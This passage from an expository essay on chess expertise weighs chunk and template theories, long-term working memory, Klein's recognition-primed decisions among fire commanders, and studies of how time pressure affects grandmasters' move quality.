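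Some of the agreement is also by design, because Gobet and Simon chose the three net sizes so that recall after five seconds would roughly match that of the three groups of players. The same nets mostly give sensible results at times other than five seconds, which is the real test. But the researchers still chose the number of chunks, and they say they have no strong independent evidence of how many a master has. In other simulations, Gobet used 100,000 chunks for masters and 1,000 for Class A players.

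Templates improve the program's recall. When Gobet and Simon switched off the template slots in the largest net, recall after ten seconds fell from 84 to 64.5 per cent, compared with an average of 92 per cent for human masters.

The most convincing evidence comes from correct results that the programs produced before anyone expected them. One is that strong players recall random boards slightly better than weaker players do. Gobet (1998), in *Memory for the Meaningless*, writes that CHREST showed this advantage before he and Simon had noticed it in people. This was "a matter of serious concern", and they went back to the old experiments. With nets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 chunks, the program recalled 10.5, 15.6 and 20.3 per cent of the pieces on random boards. Class A players, experts and masters recalled 11.7, 17.0 and 23.7 per cent.

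In *Mental Imagery and Chunks*, Waters and Gobet drew every chess piece on the corner where four squares meet instead of in the middle of its square. The pieces kept the same arrangement, so a player who recognises only how pieces relate to each other should have had no trouble. CHREST predicted a large drop in recall because its chunks are tied to squares, so it first has to shift each piece back to its square in a simulated mental image, which takes an eighth of a second per piece. The 36 players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, did remember these boards much less well.

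A master's recall may depend on more than chunks and templates. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* reports David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang's argument that experts also use strategic knowledge, which lets them see a likeness between two boards whose pieces form no common pattern. If they are right, some of the recall explained by the pattern library in CHREST comes from strategic knowledge instead, and masters could manage with fewer chunks than the simulations suggest.

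### A mental chessboard instead?

Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed a different explanation in 1995, which they called long-term working memory. Through practice, experts learn to store new information directly in long-term memory and keep cues in short-term memory to retrieve it. On this view, a strong chess player has a mental framework of the 64 squares and can attach each piece to its square and connect the pieces to familiar patterns.

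Ericsson and Kintsch's evidence includes an experiment in which Saariluoma read out positions at a rate of one piece every two seconds. In one version, skilled players recalled 91 per cent of the pieces from real games and 62 per cent from random boards. In another, they recalled 82 and 57 per cent. Since a random board has few patterns, Ericsson and Kintsch infer that players can store single pieces.

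Gobet draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. He argues that if players had a place ready for every piece, they should do much better than 60 per cent after 50 seconds, and that the old chunking theory already predicts roughly 60 per cent. Short viewing times are also a problem, because storing a full board of 32 pieces in five seconds would require storing one piece every 160 milliseconds, whereas the other memory experts Ericsson studied needed at least a second per item.

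*Long-Term Working Memory* (Gobet, 2000) turned the theory into a program with two adjustable settings, the probability of storing an item in the framework and the probability of linking it to other knowledge. When storage in the framework always succeeded, the program recalled every board perfectly, including the random ones. It came close to human results only when storage succeeded 40 per cent of the time or less. By changing the two settings, Gobet could also produce about half of all possible scores on random boards, so the theory would be hard to refute.

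This version of the theory comes from a rival, though, and Gobet had to invent many details that Ericsson and Kintsch had left open. Ericsson and Kintsch could reply that players attach whole patterns to the framework, not single pieces. That would solve the timing problem, but their theory would then depend mostly on recognising patterns, and the two theories would be hard to tell apart.

### How patterns could guide look-ahead

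Chase and Simon proposed that a chunk brings a move to mind by acting as the "if" part of an if-then rule. For example, in some positions of the French Defence, a common opening, a master sees at once that White can take the pawn on h7 with a bishop and give check.

Once the player has made the move in imagination, the patterns on the imagined board trigger further rules, and the cycle starts again.

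Gobet built this cycle into a program called SEARCH, which he described in 1997 in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*. Templates let the simulated player quickly store what it finds as it searches. They also let it think in terms of familiar types of position as well as single moves, much as a person might plan a journey by towns as well as by individual turns.

Third, a template gives the player a stable record from which to rebuild the imagined board. In CHREST, an image fades within about a quarter of a second unless something refreshes it, and moving a piece in imagination takes a tenth of a second plus a twentieth of a second for each square it crosses. Moving a bishop four squares therefore takes longer than the image lasts.

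The SEARCH model shows that recognition and look-ahead can work together in one system, and it reproduces the slightly deeper search of stronger players. But nobody has measured how often a human grandmaster's moves come from a template, a smaller chunk or a general rule of thumb, and a model's results can't establish that.

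## Intuition as recognition: from chess moves to fire commands

When an expert sees at once what to do and can't say how, people usually call it intuition. Herbert Simon thought that intuition is simply recognition, and that a good move seems to come from nowhere because the player isn't aware of matching a pattern. If he was right, intuition should also be recognition in work very different from chess, where nobody can count chunks.

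Gobet and Chassy set out his reasoning in *Expertise and Intuition*. Experts have the same mental limits as beginners and tackle unfamiliar problems with much the same methods, but they have gained a large store of if-then rules linking patterns to moves. Suppose a player once spent half an hour working out that giving up a bishop breaks open a certain arrangement of pawns around the king. The next time she sees those pawns, the sacrifice comes to mind without her having to work it out again. Intuition in this sense is the stored result of earlier thinking, her own or somebody else's.

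Simon also had evidence from physics, where experts solve routine problems in seconds by working forward from what they know, while novices tend to start from the unknown quantity and work backward.

### Is expert intuition made of parts?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart agreed with Simon that expert intuition is fast, rests on perception and takes years of practice. They disagreed with him about almost everything else, and Hubert and Simon argued bitterly over whether artificial intelligence was possible.

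In *Mind over Machine* the Dreyfus brothers describe five stages of skill. Novices follow rules regardless of context, as when a chess beginner values a knight at three pawns wherever it stands. Advanced beginners start to use features that depend on the situation, and competent people make conscious plans. Proficient people see at once what matters but still have to work out what to do. Experts see both what matters and what to do without reasoning. In routine situations, the Dreyfuses write, "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions; they do what normally works".

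On their view, an expert stores a chess position as "an unanalyzable whole" rather than as a collection of symbols with rules attached. If so, no list of chunks, however long, could capture what a grandmaster knows. They also made the good objection that a position contains several chunks, each of which may suggest a different move, so Simon has to explain how the player ends up with one.

The Dreyfuses' evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one informal experiment, an international master had to add up numbers while playing a slightly weaker master, and he "more than held his own". They concluded that an expert can play fluently without time to analyse, but they do not report how far apart the two players were, or whether the stronger one played worse than usual. Gobet and Chassy cite larger, controlled experiments by Robbins and colleagues, in which players chose substantially worse moves when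 a second task occupied their attention. Those experiments used tactical positions, where precise calculation matters most, so the Dreyfuses could answer that their master had won by long-range judgment. Gobet and Chassy doubt this, because nearly every game between masters has tactical moments.

The Dreyfuses also claimed that programs relying on search could not reach expert level at games as complex as chess. Deep Blue's success disproved this, but it searched so much that its success is little evidence of how people play.

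Saariluoma's experiment is more direct evidence against the idea of an unanalysable whole. Players did well at remembering boards made from quarters of four games, although nobody could have stored such a board as a whole. The experiment tested memory, not move choice, but the result is hard to explain unless people recognise parts.

Simon's account had gaps too. His programs either never reached a high level of skill or reached it only with knowledge that a programmer had written in by hand. He also said little about emotion, which many experts mention when they describe an intuition.

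Gobet and Chassy think template theory can fill these gaps. A player who recognises a template grasps most of the position at once, even though the template has parts. According to CHREST, a person is conscious of what is in short-term memory and the mental image, but not of the tests that led there, which would explain why experts can't say where a move came from. A related program called CHUMP chooses between competing moves by a kind of vote. It counts how many recognised patterns are linked to each move, and how often that move occurred with each pattern in training. It still plays weakly because it never looks ahead.

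Their account of emotion is only a proposal, which they had not built into a program. A pattern that has often come before a lost game might become linked to a feeling of unease, which would draw the player's attention to the danger.

Gobet and Chassy are judging two rivals of a theory that Gobet helped create, and most of the successes they cite for it concern memory. But they explain step by step how the process could work, which the Dreyfuses never managed to do. The Dreyfuses suggested that the brain might work like a hologram, then dropped the idea and considered neural networks. In 1992 Hubert Dreyfus wrote that the neural network approach was probably getting "its deserved chance to fail". That forecast now looks wrong, but the success of neural networks helps the brothers' case, because a neural network does not store its skill as a list of symbols and rules.

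### Commanders who said they never made decisions

The psychologist Gary Klein reached similar conclusions in a different way. In 1985 his company was working for the US Army, which wanted to know how people make hard decisions under time pressure. Klein chose to study fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire. He and his colleagues expected the commanders to compare just two options because they would have no time to weigh many, and they considered this hypothesis radical.

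In *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, a talk to wildland firefighters, Klein (1995) recalled fire officers telling him that they had never made any decisions. He pressed one of them to describe his latest fire, an ordinary house fire, and asked why he had gone inside with the hose when he could have sprayed from the street. The officer said that he obviously had to go in, because water from outside would only have driven the fire deeper into the house. He had noticed the type of fire, the structure of the house and its distance from neighbouring houses, but it had never occurred to him that he could do anything else.

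Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. The expert recognises the situation as typical and takes the first action that comes to mind, checking it beforehand by imagining the outcome if there is time. Having recognised the situation, the expert knows what to expect next, which cues to watch, which goals are realistic and what people normally do. Klein distinguishes three versions of the process in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (1997).

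The house fire is an example of a simple match, in which the officer recognised the situation and acted. Klein thinks simple matches are probably the most common case.

When a situation is unclear or something doesn't fit, the expert has to diagnose it, and can do so by building a story that accounts for all the signs. A commander in the 1985 study went to an apartment building expecting a rubbish fire in the basement. He found flames climbing the laundry chute and sent a hose to the second floor, because a fire moving up a shaft has to be stopped from above. Then he learned that the fire had passed the third floor, and saw smoke under the roof at the front of the building. He worked out that the flames must have gone up the chute to the fourth-floor ceiling and spread along the hall. He stopped fighting the fire, called for more crews and started a search for the occupants.

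In the remaining version, the expert recognizes the kind of situation but isn't sure the usual action will work. He imagines carrying it out, which Klein calls mental simulation. If he finds a flaw, he tries to repair it, and if he can't, he moves on to the next most typical action.

### A rescue from an overpass

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), the full report of the 1985 study, describes a case that shows mental simulation particularly well. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, barely conscious, on the metal supports of a sign. Two firefighters had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs. The commander had to find a way to secure her.

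He recognised a standard problem and thought of a standard piece of equipment, a harness that snaps onto the victim from the front. But the woman was lying face down. He imagined his crew turning her over and saw that this would endanger them and her. Fastening the harness from behind would strain her back badly. He rejected the harness and thought of the usual alternative, a rescue strap, but that also goes on from the front. He couldn't think of another way to use the strap that was simple enough to talk his crew through.

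Then he remembered the belts that firefighters wear to clip themselves to their ladders. A ladder belt has a single buckle and goes on easily from behind. He called for one less than a minute after he arrived.

He had considered four options one at a time, without comparing them, and stopped at the first that seemed good enough. Klein connects this with Simon's older idea that people often look for a satisfactory option because finding the best one would take too long.

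Only part of this was recognition. The harness and the strap came to mind because rescuers normally used them, but rejecting them required looking ahead, even if only a step or two. Klein and colleagues compare this to the way de Groot's grandmasters explored a favourite move further. The belt was not a stored response, since nobody there had used one for such a rescue before. The commander seems to have found it by asking what would fasten from behind. Diagnosing the fire in the laundry chute also took deliberate reasoning, because he had to infer a chain of events he couldn't see.

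So Klein's model involves more than recognition, although people often cite it as a model of recognition alone. It supports the idea that experts have learned many patterns with actions attached. It gives much less support to the claim that experts can do without general cognition, because imagining an outcome and improvising with a belt look like abilities that people use in every part of life.

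The rescue also shows how an expert can miss something simple. As the woman began to slip, a crew on a ladder below said they were ready to catch her, and the commander had her lowered. The belt was made for a sturdy firefighter in a thick coat, so she slid through it and fell, luckily into the arms of the crew. He realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope around her wrists. Firefighters no longer thought of ropes as main rescue tools.

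### How often did they compare options?

Klein's team interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years of experience and each had at least 12. The officers described 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires, which the team had chosen because they were difficult or unusual. Each officer told the whole story first. The interviewers then built a timeline with him and asked, for each decision, what other options he had considered and how he had chosen.

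This produced 156 decision points. A decision point was any moment when the commander could reasonably have done something else, whether or not he had thought of it. The researchers sorted the points by how he had chosen, and kept a week-long fire at an oil pumping station separate because it was so unlike the others:

| How the commander chose | Other incidents | Pumping-station fire | Share of all 156 |
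|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 114 | 10 | 79.5% |
| Was reminded of one particular past event | 3 | 0 | 1.9% |
| Constructed a new option | 7 | 4 | 7.1% |
| Deliberately compared options | 10 | 8 | 11.5% |

Publications differ on how often commanders compared options. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986) puts the figure at under 12 per cent. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco published an edited version of the study in 2010, which keeps that figure and reports that commanders relied on recognition in over 80 per cent of cases. Both figures match the table, where 18 comparisons out of 156 is 11.5 per cent and the two kinds of recognition together make 81.4 per cent.

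The full report also gives shares based on other counts. Somebody identified more than one option at 28 decision points (18 per cent), which is a looser test than comparing options. The commander reported weighing one option against another at 16 points (10 per cent), and Klein and colleagues do not explain why this is 16 and not 18. Without the pumping station, the share of comparisons falls to 7.5 per cent. A fair summary is that commanders reported comparing options at about one in nine decision points. By 1997 Klein was writing that they had reported no comparisons at all, which overstates the result.

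When the commanders did compare options, they kept the comparison simple, and none of them drew up a list of pros and cons. One had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and he chose a ladder rather than the remains of the staircase because the ladder was safer.

The number of comparisons is probably more reliable than the percentage, because the researchers largely created the decision points themselves. The officers usually couldn't name an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes had to suggest something. A team that looked harder for decision points would have found more decisions without a comparison, which would have lowered the percentage even though the commanders had acted the same way.

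The team did not formally check the coding either. Each incident took three to seven hours to code, so they did not have two people code the same incidents independently to see whether they agreed. Instead, other team members read and criticised the results.

### What people remember of a decision

People may not remember a comparison that lasted two seconds, and 11 of the 32 incidents were more than three years old. People also tend to explain their actions afterwards in ways that make sense to them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued from laboratory experiments that people often don't know what influenced them.

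One captain's story shows the difficulty. Ten years before the interview, he had led a crew into a house and sprayed the flames he could see, but the room stayed very hot and was strangely quiet. He ordered his men out, and shortly afterwards the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. In one part of their report, Klein and colleagues write that he had no idea what was going on and put his decision down to a "sixth sense". In their summary of his interview, he explains quite clearly that when you cool something it should become cool, and this room didn't. He may have noticed this at the time or worked it out in the ten years that followed.

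Klein's team asked officers to relive what they had seen and heard rather than simply asking why they had acted. They began by looking for comparisons between options, so an officer who wanted to please them would have reported too many. They also chose difficult incidents, which should have involved more deliberation than routine ones. These precautions give good reason to believe that commanders seldom compared options consciously. But the interviews can't show what happened outside awareness, and Klein and colleagues treat them as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

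The decision times also leave out diagnosis. The officers estimated that they had chosen an action in under a minute for 132 of the 156 decisions, but this excludes the time they spent working out what was going on, which Klein and colleagues admit is often the most important part. A study that timed the diagnosis as well would probably have found more deliberate thought.

The pumping-station fire shows what experienced people do when they have no familiar pattern to draw on. A huge oil tank had ruptured and caught fire in midwinter, and the crews, from six small towns, had never seen anything like it. They argued over what to do, stumbled around for two days and took the third day off to plan. One commander said that "our heads were like stone". They then brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and who saw almost immediately what was needed. Eight of the study's 18 comparisons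 between options come from this fire. Many of its decisions were group decisions, and people in a group have to compare options aloud, so the lack of familiar patterns may not be the only reason for so many comparisons. But the crews clearly made little progress by general reasoning alone.

Later studies of tank platoon leaders, design engineers, wildland firefighters and others gave broadly similar results. Klein says recognition accounted for 50 to 95 per cent of experienced people's decisions. He expects people to compare options more when they have plenty of time, must justify their choice, or need the best option rather than a workable one. A serious chess game meets at least two of those conditions, so a grandmaster might well deliberate more than a fire commander.

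### Is the first idea a good one?

*Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on Gary Klein's website, gives the model's "most critical assertion" as the claim that experience can make the first option a person considers a plausible one. The fire study can't test this because Klein and colleagues wanted to know how commanders decided, not whether they decided correctly, and nobody could rerun a fire to see if another plan would have worked better.

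It is easier to test with chess players. In 1995 Klein, Wolf, Militello and Zsambok gave 16 skilled players four difficult positions and asked them to think aloud. They recorded the first move each player mentioned, even if the player later chose another. Grandmasters had already analysed the positions and awarded points to the 20 of 124 legal moves they considered playable. By Klein's account, 41 of the 64 first moves were playable by this standard. Players choosing legal moves at random would have named about ten playable ones.

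That is strong evidence that first ideas are much better than chance. But beating chance is easy, because most legal moves in a chess position are pointless and even a modest club player never thinks of them. The result also doesn't show that a player's first idea is better than the second or third.

In 2003, after a study of handball players, Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab proposed a stronger claim, known as the Take-the-First heuristic. They argued that options come to an experienced person's mind roughly in order of quality, so it makes sense to think of only a few and usually choose the first.

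In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) tested this with 34 chess players, most of them at a university championship in Budapest. Each player saw four positions. They had 15 seconds to write down the best move, another 45 seconds to list other candidates, and then four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Two grandmasters rated the moves with the help of a chess engine, from 1 for a blunder to 5 for the best.

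Only the ten masters, rated 2400 and above, showed the expected pattern, with their first candidate reliably better than their second and third. For the 14 players rated 2000 to 2399 and the ten rated below 2000, the order made no clear difference. The masters also did about as well after 15 seconds as after the extra four minutes, while the others improved. With so few players, however, this contrast was not statistically reliable.

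Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment online with 92 weaker players from the German Chess Association's mailing list, using the same positions and time limits. The first move got slightly higher ratings than the later ones, but a difference that large would turn up about one time in six even if the order made no difference. The players kept their first move as their final choice only 37 per cent of the time. Somebody who picked at random from two or three candidates would keep the first about as often, though Raab and colleagues take the result as a sign that the players relied on the heuristic.

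They also conclude that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones. That is hard to accept, because in their own data the moves averaged 2.32 on the grandmasters' scale under time pressure and 2.93 without it.

The two experiments suggest that a player has to be very strong before their first idea is reliably their best. This would make sense if players need to know a very large number of patterns before the right one comes to mind first. However, the evidence for the masters' advantage comes from ten people and four positions, and the larger experiment included no comparable group of masters.

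Both experiments also asked players to write down the *best* move they could find in 15 seconds, which is slightly different from their first thought. A master can consider and reject several moves in that time, so the first move on the list may already have been chosen over others. Klein's method of asking players to think aloud comes closer to capturing the first idea, although a player may still discard a move before mentioning it.

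Medvegy and colleagues had expected masters to list fewer candidate moves than weaker players, since a person with a good first move needs others less. The masters listed more, 3.6 on average against 2.8 for the weakest group, though this difference could be due to chance. In the German sample, higher-rated players listed reliably more moves in both tactical positions. Stronger players may just find moves faster and so list more in 45 seconds. But having a good move in mind does not seem to keep them from looking at others, at least when asked.

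## How well experts perform with little time to think

Masters keep considering other moves even after they think of a good one. Psychologists have tried to measure how much this search helps by studying games that leave little time for it. Search takes much longer than recognition, so if a grandmaster plays nearly as well with a few seconds per move as with three minutes, recognition probably accounts for most of the skill.

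This reasoning assumes that players in a fast game rely on recognition without search, which is only roughly true. A few seconds are enough to look two or three half-moves ahead, and players can also think while the opponent's clock is running. Montero (2019), in *Chess and the conscious mind*, argues from two small studies and players' own reports that people deliberate consciously even when each side has one minute for the whole game. Players also divide their time unevenly between moves. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, cite a study by Chang and Lane of blitz games, which usually give each player a few minutes, in which strong players in particular spent a good deal of time on a few selected moves.

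Playing fast also reduces recognition, because players can't recognise patterns in later positions they have no time to imagine. When Gobet gave his SEARCH program 150,000 chunks to represent a grandmaster, chunks and templates suggested 85 per cent of the moves it generated while looking ahead. The drop in quality in fast games could therefore understate or overstate the value of search, because players still do some search but also lose some recognition, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

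An early study by Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) compared three masters with three class B players, who rank two classes below expert. The class B players chose worse moves in blitz than in slower games, while the masters seemed unaffected. But the judges who graded the moves by hand saw no difference between the two groups in the slower games, even though the masters' ratings implied that they should win nearly every time. Since the judges missed so large a gap in skill, they could easily have missed the effect of haste on the masters.

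### Kasparov against whole teams

In 1996 Gobet and Simon used Elo ratings instead. Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, had played matches against national teams in which he faced four to eight strong opponents at once. If each opponent took the usual three minutes per move, Kasparov had 22 to 45 seconds for each of his own.

The Elo formula can be run backwards to turn the result of such a match into a rating. If a player scores a share *s* of the points,

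performance = opponents' average rating + 400 × log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

Suppose Kasparov scored 4½ out of 6 against a team with an average rating of 2500. A 75% score corresponds to a rating 191 points above the opponents' average, so he played like someone rated 2691.

Kasparov's ordinary rating was about 2750, and the 1996 study put his strength in these matches at 2646. Gobet added four more matches and gives a median of 2682. Over a hundred games, a player rated 2750 should score about 65 points against one rated 2646 and about 60 against one rated 2682.

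Gobet and Simon considered this a small loss and concluded that recognition matters more than search at this level. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, doubt that Kasparov would have agreed. Losing 100 rating points would have dropped him to around tenth in the world at the time, and to around sixtieth when their paper was written. Both descriptions are fair. The loss was large by the standards of the world's best players, but Kasparov under time pressure was still far above the 2500 or so that makes a grandmaster, so most of what separates a grandmaster from a club player evidently remains when time is short.

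The estimate is also rough. The middle half of Kasparov's match results spanned about 200 rating points, which isn't surprising when a match has so few games. In the example above, another half point would have raised the performance rating from 2691 to 2780.

Preparation makes the result harder to interpret. Kasparov was famous for his analysis of openings, and a player who knows which team he will face can study its members' games beforehand. Prepared moves take almost no time at the board, but someone had to work them out at home, often through a great deal of search. If Kasparov owed part of his results to such moves, the matches understate how much his play depended on look-ahead. On the other hand, he had to keep switching between boards, so he may have lost some points because of interruptions rather than a lack of search.

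### Counting the blunders

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst avoided some of these problems in 2003 by examining the moves themselves. Leading grandmasters met every year at a tournament in Monaco, where each pair played one rapid game, with less than 30 seconds per move on average, and one blindfold game at about the same speed. Chabris and Hearst compared the games from 1993 to 1998 with classical games between the same players, played at about three minutes per move. They used a chess engine to find blunders, defined as moves at least one and a half pawns worse than the engine's choice.

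Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, later checked the Monaco games with a stronger engine and added the tournaments from 2002 to 2007. These are the blunders per 1,000 moves:

| | Classical | Rapid | Blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chabris and Hearst, 1993–1998 | 5.02 | 6.85 | 7.63 |
| Jeremic and colleagues, 1993–1998 | not tested | 7.21 | 9.02 |
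| Jeremic and colleagues, 2002–2007 | not tested | 5.84 | 8.42 |

Chabris and Hearst found reliably more blunders in rapid than in classical games and took this as evidence against the view that recognition matters more than search. Gobet replied that the increase is small. The players had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36.5 per cent more blunders, which adds fewer than two blunders per 1,000 moves. He argued that if good play depended mainly on search, cutting the search to a sixth should have harmed play far more.

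That argument is weaker than it looks, because search gives diminishing returns. A player who considers four moves at every turn needs four times as long to look one half-move further ahead. Cutting the time to a sixth reduces the search depth by only about 1.3 half-moves, so even someone who relied entirely on search might not play much worse. Two extra blunders per 1,000 moves are also more serious than they sound. The rapid games averaged 49 moves per side. At that length, players would make about one blunder every two games at classical speed and two every three games at rapid speed, and strong players regard an advantage of one and a half pawns as enough to win.

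Gobet concedes that nobody can say whether the increase in blunders is large without knowing how often weaker players blunder or having a theory that predicts a number. He also points out that one blunder may make the next more likely, and that a few players may have made most of the blunders, so the statistical test Chabris and Hearst used was not appropriate.

Players may blunder more in rapid games partly because they lack practice at playing fast. The rate of blunders in rapid games fell between the two periods, and Jeremic and colleagues suggest that players had adapted after the World Chess Federation shortened the time limits in most tournaments from 2000 on. But the later players also had higher ratings, so they may simply have been better. Chabris and Hearst found no reliable difference between rapid and blindfold games, but Jeremic and colleagues found one in the later tournaments,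 so seeing the board seems to help even the best players.

Vidulich and Tsang compared standard and blitz games played by 20 grandmasters, including Kasparov, at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands. Each of the 104 pairs consisted of a standard game, at about three minutes per move, and a blitz game between the same two players, at about seven and a half seconds per move. They counted every move for which their chess engine found a better one, including small errors as well as large blunders.

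| | Standard | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Moves worse than the engine's choice | 20% | 27% |
| Average cost of those moves, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Average cost over all moves, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Eighteen of the 20 players did worse in blitz. The losers of the standard games gave away 0.39 pawns per move and the winners 0.15, so the average grandmaster in blitz played about as inaccurately as the loser of a standard game.

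This is good evidence that time matters a great deal for top players. Vidulich and Tsang go further and conclude that intuition is not the primary basis of expertise, but the results aren't enough to settle that. Even with a twenty-fourth of the usual time, the grandmasters played moves that the engine could not improve on in 73 per cent of cases. Because no weaker players took part, we also can't tell from the study whether a grandmaster in a hurry plays like a slightly weaker grandmaster or like an ordinary master.

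### Why 81 per cent of the variance is not 81 per cent of the skill

The most quoted figure in this debate comes from *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004), which compared results from three samples of blitz tournaments with the players' ordinary ratings. Players had less than 5 per cent of the normal time, yet their results closely matched their ratings. According to Vidulich and Tsang, blitz results accounted for between 64 and 81 per cent of the variance in ratings.

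Variance here measures how much players' ratings differ from one another. If blitz results account for 81 per cent of it, the correlation between blitz results and ratings is 0.9, since 0.9² is 0.81. Someone who knew only the blitz results could therefore predict the ratings quite accurately. This doesn't mean that fast recognition makes up 81 per cent of chess skill.

Imagine three players who all become 300 points weaker when they have to play fast:

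| | Strength in slow games | Strength in blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2600 | 2300 |
| Ben | 2400 | 2100 |
| Carla | 2200 | 1900 |

Blitz strength accounts for all of the variance in slow strength here, yet each player is 300 rating points stronger with the extra time. If Anna played a hundred games at normal speed against herself at blitz speed, the slower Anna should score about 85 points. If the extra time helps only by allowing more search, search adds 300 rating points to the strength of all three players but explains none of the difference between them.

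The results of a blitz tournament can't show such a loss, because all the players are short of time. Anna still leads Ben by 200 points and should still score about 76 points in 100 games against him. To measure the loss, a researcher has to compare fast play with something outside the tournament, such as a chess engine's evaluation of the moves or the play of opponents who have plenty of time, as Kasparov's did.

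We would also expect a high correlation if search mattered a great deal and good recognisers were usually good calculators too. Years of serious practice probably improve both skills. Similarly, a runner's time over ten kilometres predicts her marathon time well, even though stamina over the last 32 kilometres matters. The percentage also depends on who enters the tournament, because the order of finish is easier to predict when the field ranges from club players to grandmasters than when everyone has a similar rating.

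For the same reasons, the remaining 19 per cent does not measure the contribution of search. Some of it must be luck, because a tournament has a limited number of games, and some may reflect how well players manage their time. Burns writes that search undoubtedly matters.

Burns also predicted that fast games would narrow the gap between players, because they leave less room for differences in search, and that this effect would be smaller among stronger players. The tournament results matched both predictions. But van Harreveld and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the strongest players after examining games at different speeds on an online chess server, along with world championship matches. In both sets of games, differences in skill predicted the result less well as the time limits got tighter.

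Suppose a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores 76 per cent in slow games but only 70 per cent in fast ones. A score of 70 per cent corresponds to a lead of 147 points, so playing faster has cut the advantage by about a quarter. If strong players relied mainly on recognition and weak players mainly on search, having less time should hurt the weak players more and widen the gap. Van Harreveld and colleagues conclude that slow processes such as search are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

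The result counts against the idea that players stop needing search as they improve. But some of the narrowing may have nothing to do with search, because fast games also produce more accidents, such as running out of time in a winning position, and these help the weaker player whatever the source of the stronger player's skill.

### What more thinking adds to a first idea

A more direct test is to give players one position and see whether their choice improves as they think. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave players tactical positions and asked them to think aloud for up to five minutes. They then used a chess program to compare the first move each player mentioned with the move that player finally chose. The stronger group's average rating was 2194, close to master level, and the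 weaker group's was 1836.

Both groups' final moves were reliably better than their first ideas, especially in difficult positions. Overall, players kept the first move they mentioned only 45 per cent of the time. In easy positions, the stronger players kept it 73 per cent of the time and the weaker players 50 per cent. In difficult positions, the two groups kept it about equally often, the stronger players 22 per cent of the time and the weaker players 25 per cent.

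Because this compares the same person's moves in the same position, neither the player's talent nor the difficulty of the position can explain the improvement. The comparison may still exaggerate how much people need to deliberate. A player who says "let me look at the knight move first" isn't necessarily claiming it is best, and might have played something else if forced to move at once. Moxley and colleagues also used only tactical positions, where haste may do the most harm. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, less skilled players were more vulnerable in tactics than in long-term strategy, especially under time pressure.

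Extra time can help only when a player's quick choice isn't the best one. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, show this with two positions that each came up more than 12,000 times on the website Lichess, in games with one to fifteen minutes per player. In one position, an engine searching only one half-move ahead found the best move. In the other, a deeper search found a move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

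In the first position, players with more time did no better. In the second, weaker players chose much better moves when they had more time. Stronger players also improved, but they already chose quite good moves in the fastest games. This fits the idea that a strong player recognises what a weaker player has to work out. However, these are only two positions, and players on the site choose their own time limits, so those who play one-minute games may differ from those who play longer ones.

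### Why the quickest moves are often the best

A large study seems to contradict this. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) found that professionals rated 2500 or higher were more likely to choose the move the engine ranked best when they moved quickly. They analysed more than 215,000 moves, leaving out each player's first 15 because professionals often know these by heart.

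Sunde and colleagues compared each player's moves only with that player's other moves in the same game. They also controlled for the time left on the clock, how many positions the engine had to examine, and how much better the best move was than the second best. Even so, in classical games each additional minute of thought was associated with a 1.8 percentage point lower chance of playing the best move. The pattern also appeared in rapid and blitz games and was not limited to obvious moves. When the researchers divided the moves into ten groups by thinking time, the chance of finding the best move fell steadily from the fastest group to the slowest.

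LMU's *Complex decisions* (2026), a press release from Sunde's university in Munich, sums up the finding as "The faster the better". Sunde explains there that when measurable difficulty stays the same, "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions". The study gives no reason to think less, though a reader could easily take these statements as advice to do so.

Chess players move at once when they recognise what to do and think when they don't, so their slow moves tend to come in harder positions. Similarly, the exam questions that take a student longest are probably the ones with the most wrong answers, because they are the hardest, and the student would have done even worse by answering them in ten seconds. The controls can't remove this effect completely, because they measure what is difficult for an engine, and a position that an engine solves quickly may contain a quiet retreat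 that a human finds very hard to see. Sunde and colleagues themselves think that long thinking times reflect how hard a position feels to the player.

The effect of thinking time on move quality can be measured only when limits are imposed from outside. When players have plenty of time, their fast moves are mostly ones they felt sure about, whereas players about to run out of time also rush many moves that need more thought. Even in Sunde's data, players who spent equally long on a move chose slightly better when they had more time left.

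Vidulich and Tsang observed both kinds of fast move in the same games. They examined 11 world championship matches involving seven world champions, in which each player had to make 40 moves in 150 minutes. The champions spent more than six minutes per move on moves 11 to 20, but less than two minutes on moves 36 to 40, when the deadline was close. From move 21 onwards, moves that took less than a minute hurt the players less on average than slower ones, as Sunde's results would suggest. The exception was the last five moves before the deadline, when fast moves did much more harm on average.

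After move 40, when the players received more time, they slowed down and played better. Positions don't suddenly become easy at move 41, so lack of time probably caused most of the earlier errors. But some players who blundered badly just before the deadline may have resigned, and having fewer one-sided games left in the sample could explain some of the improvement.

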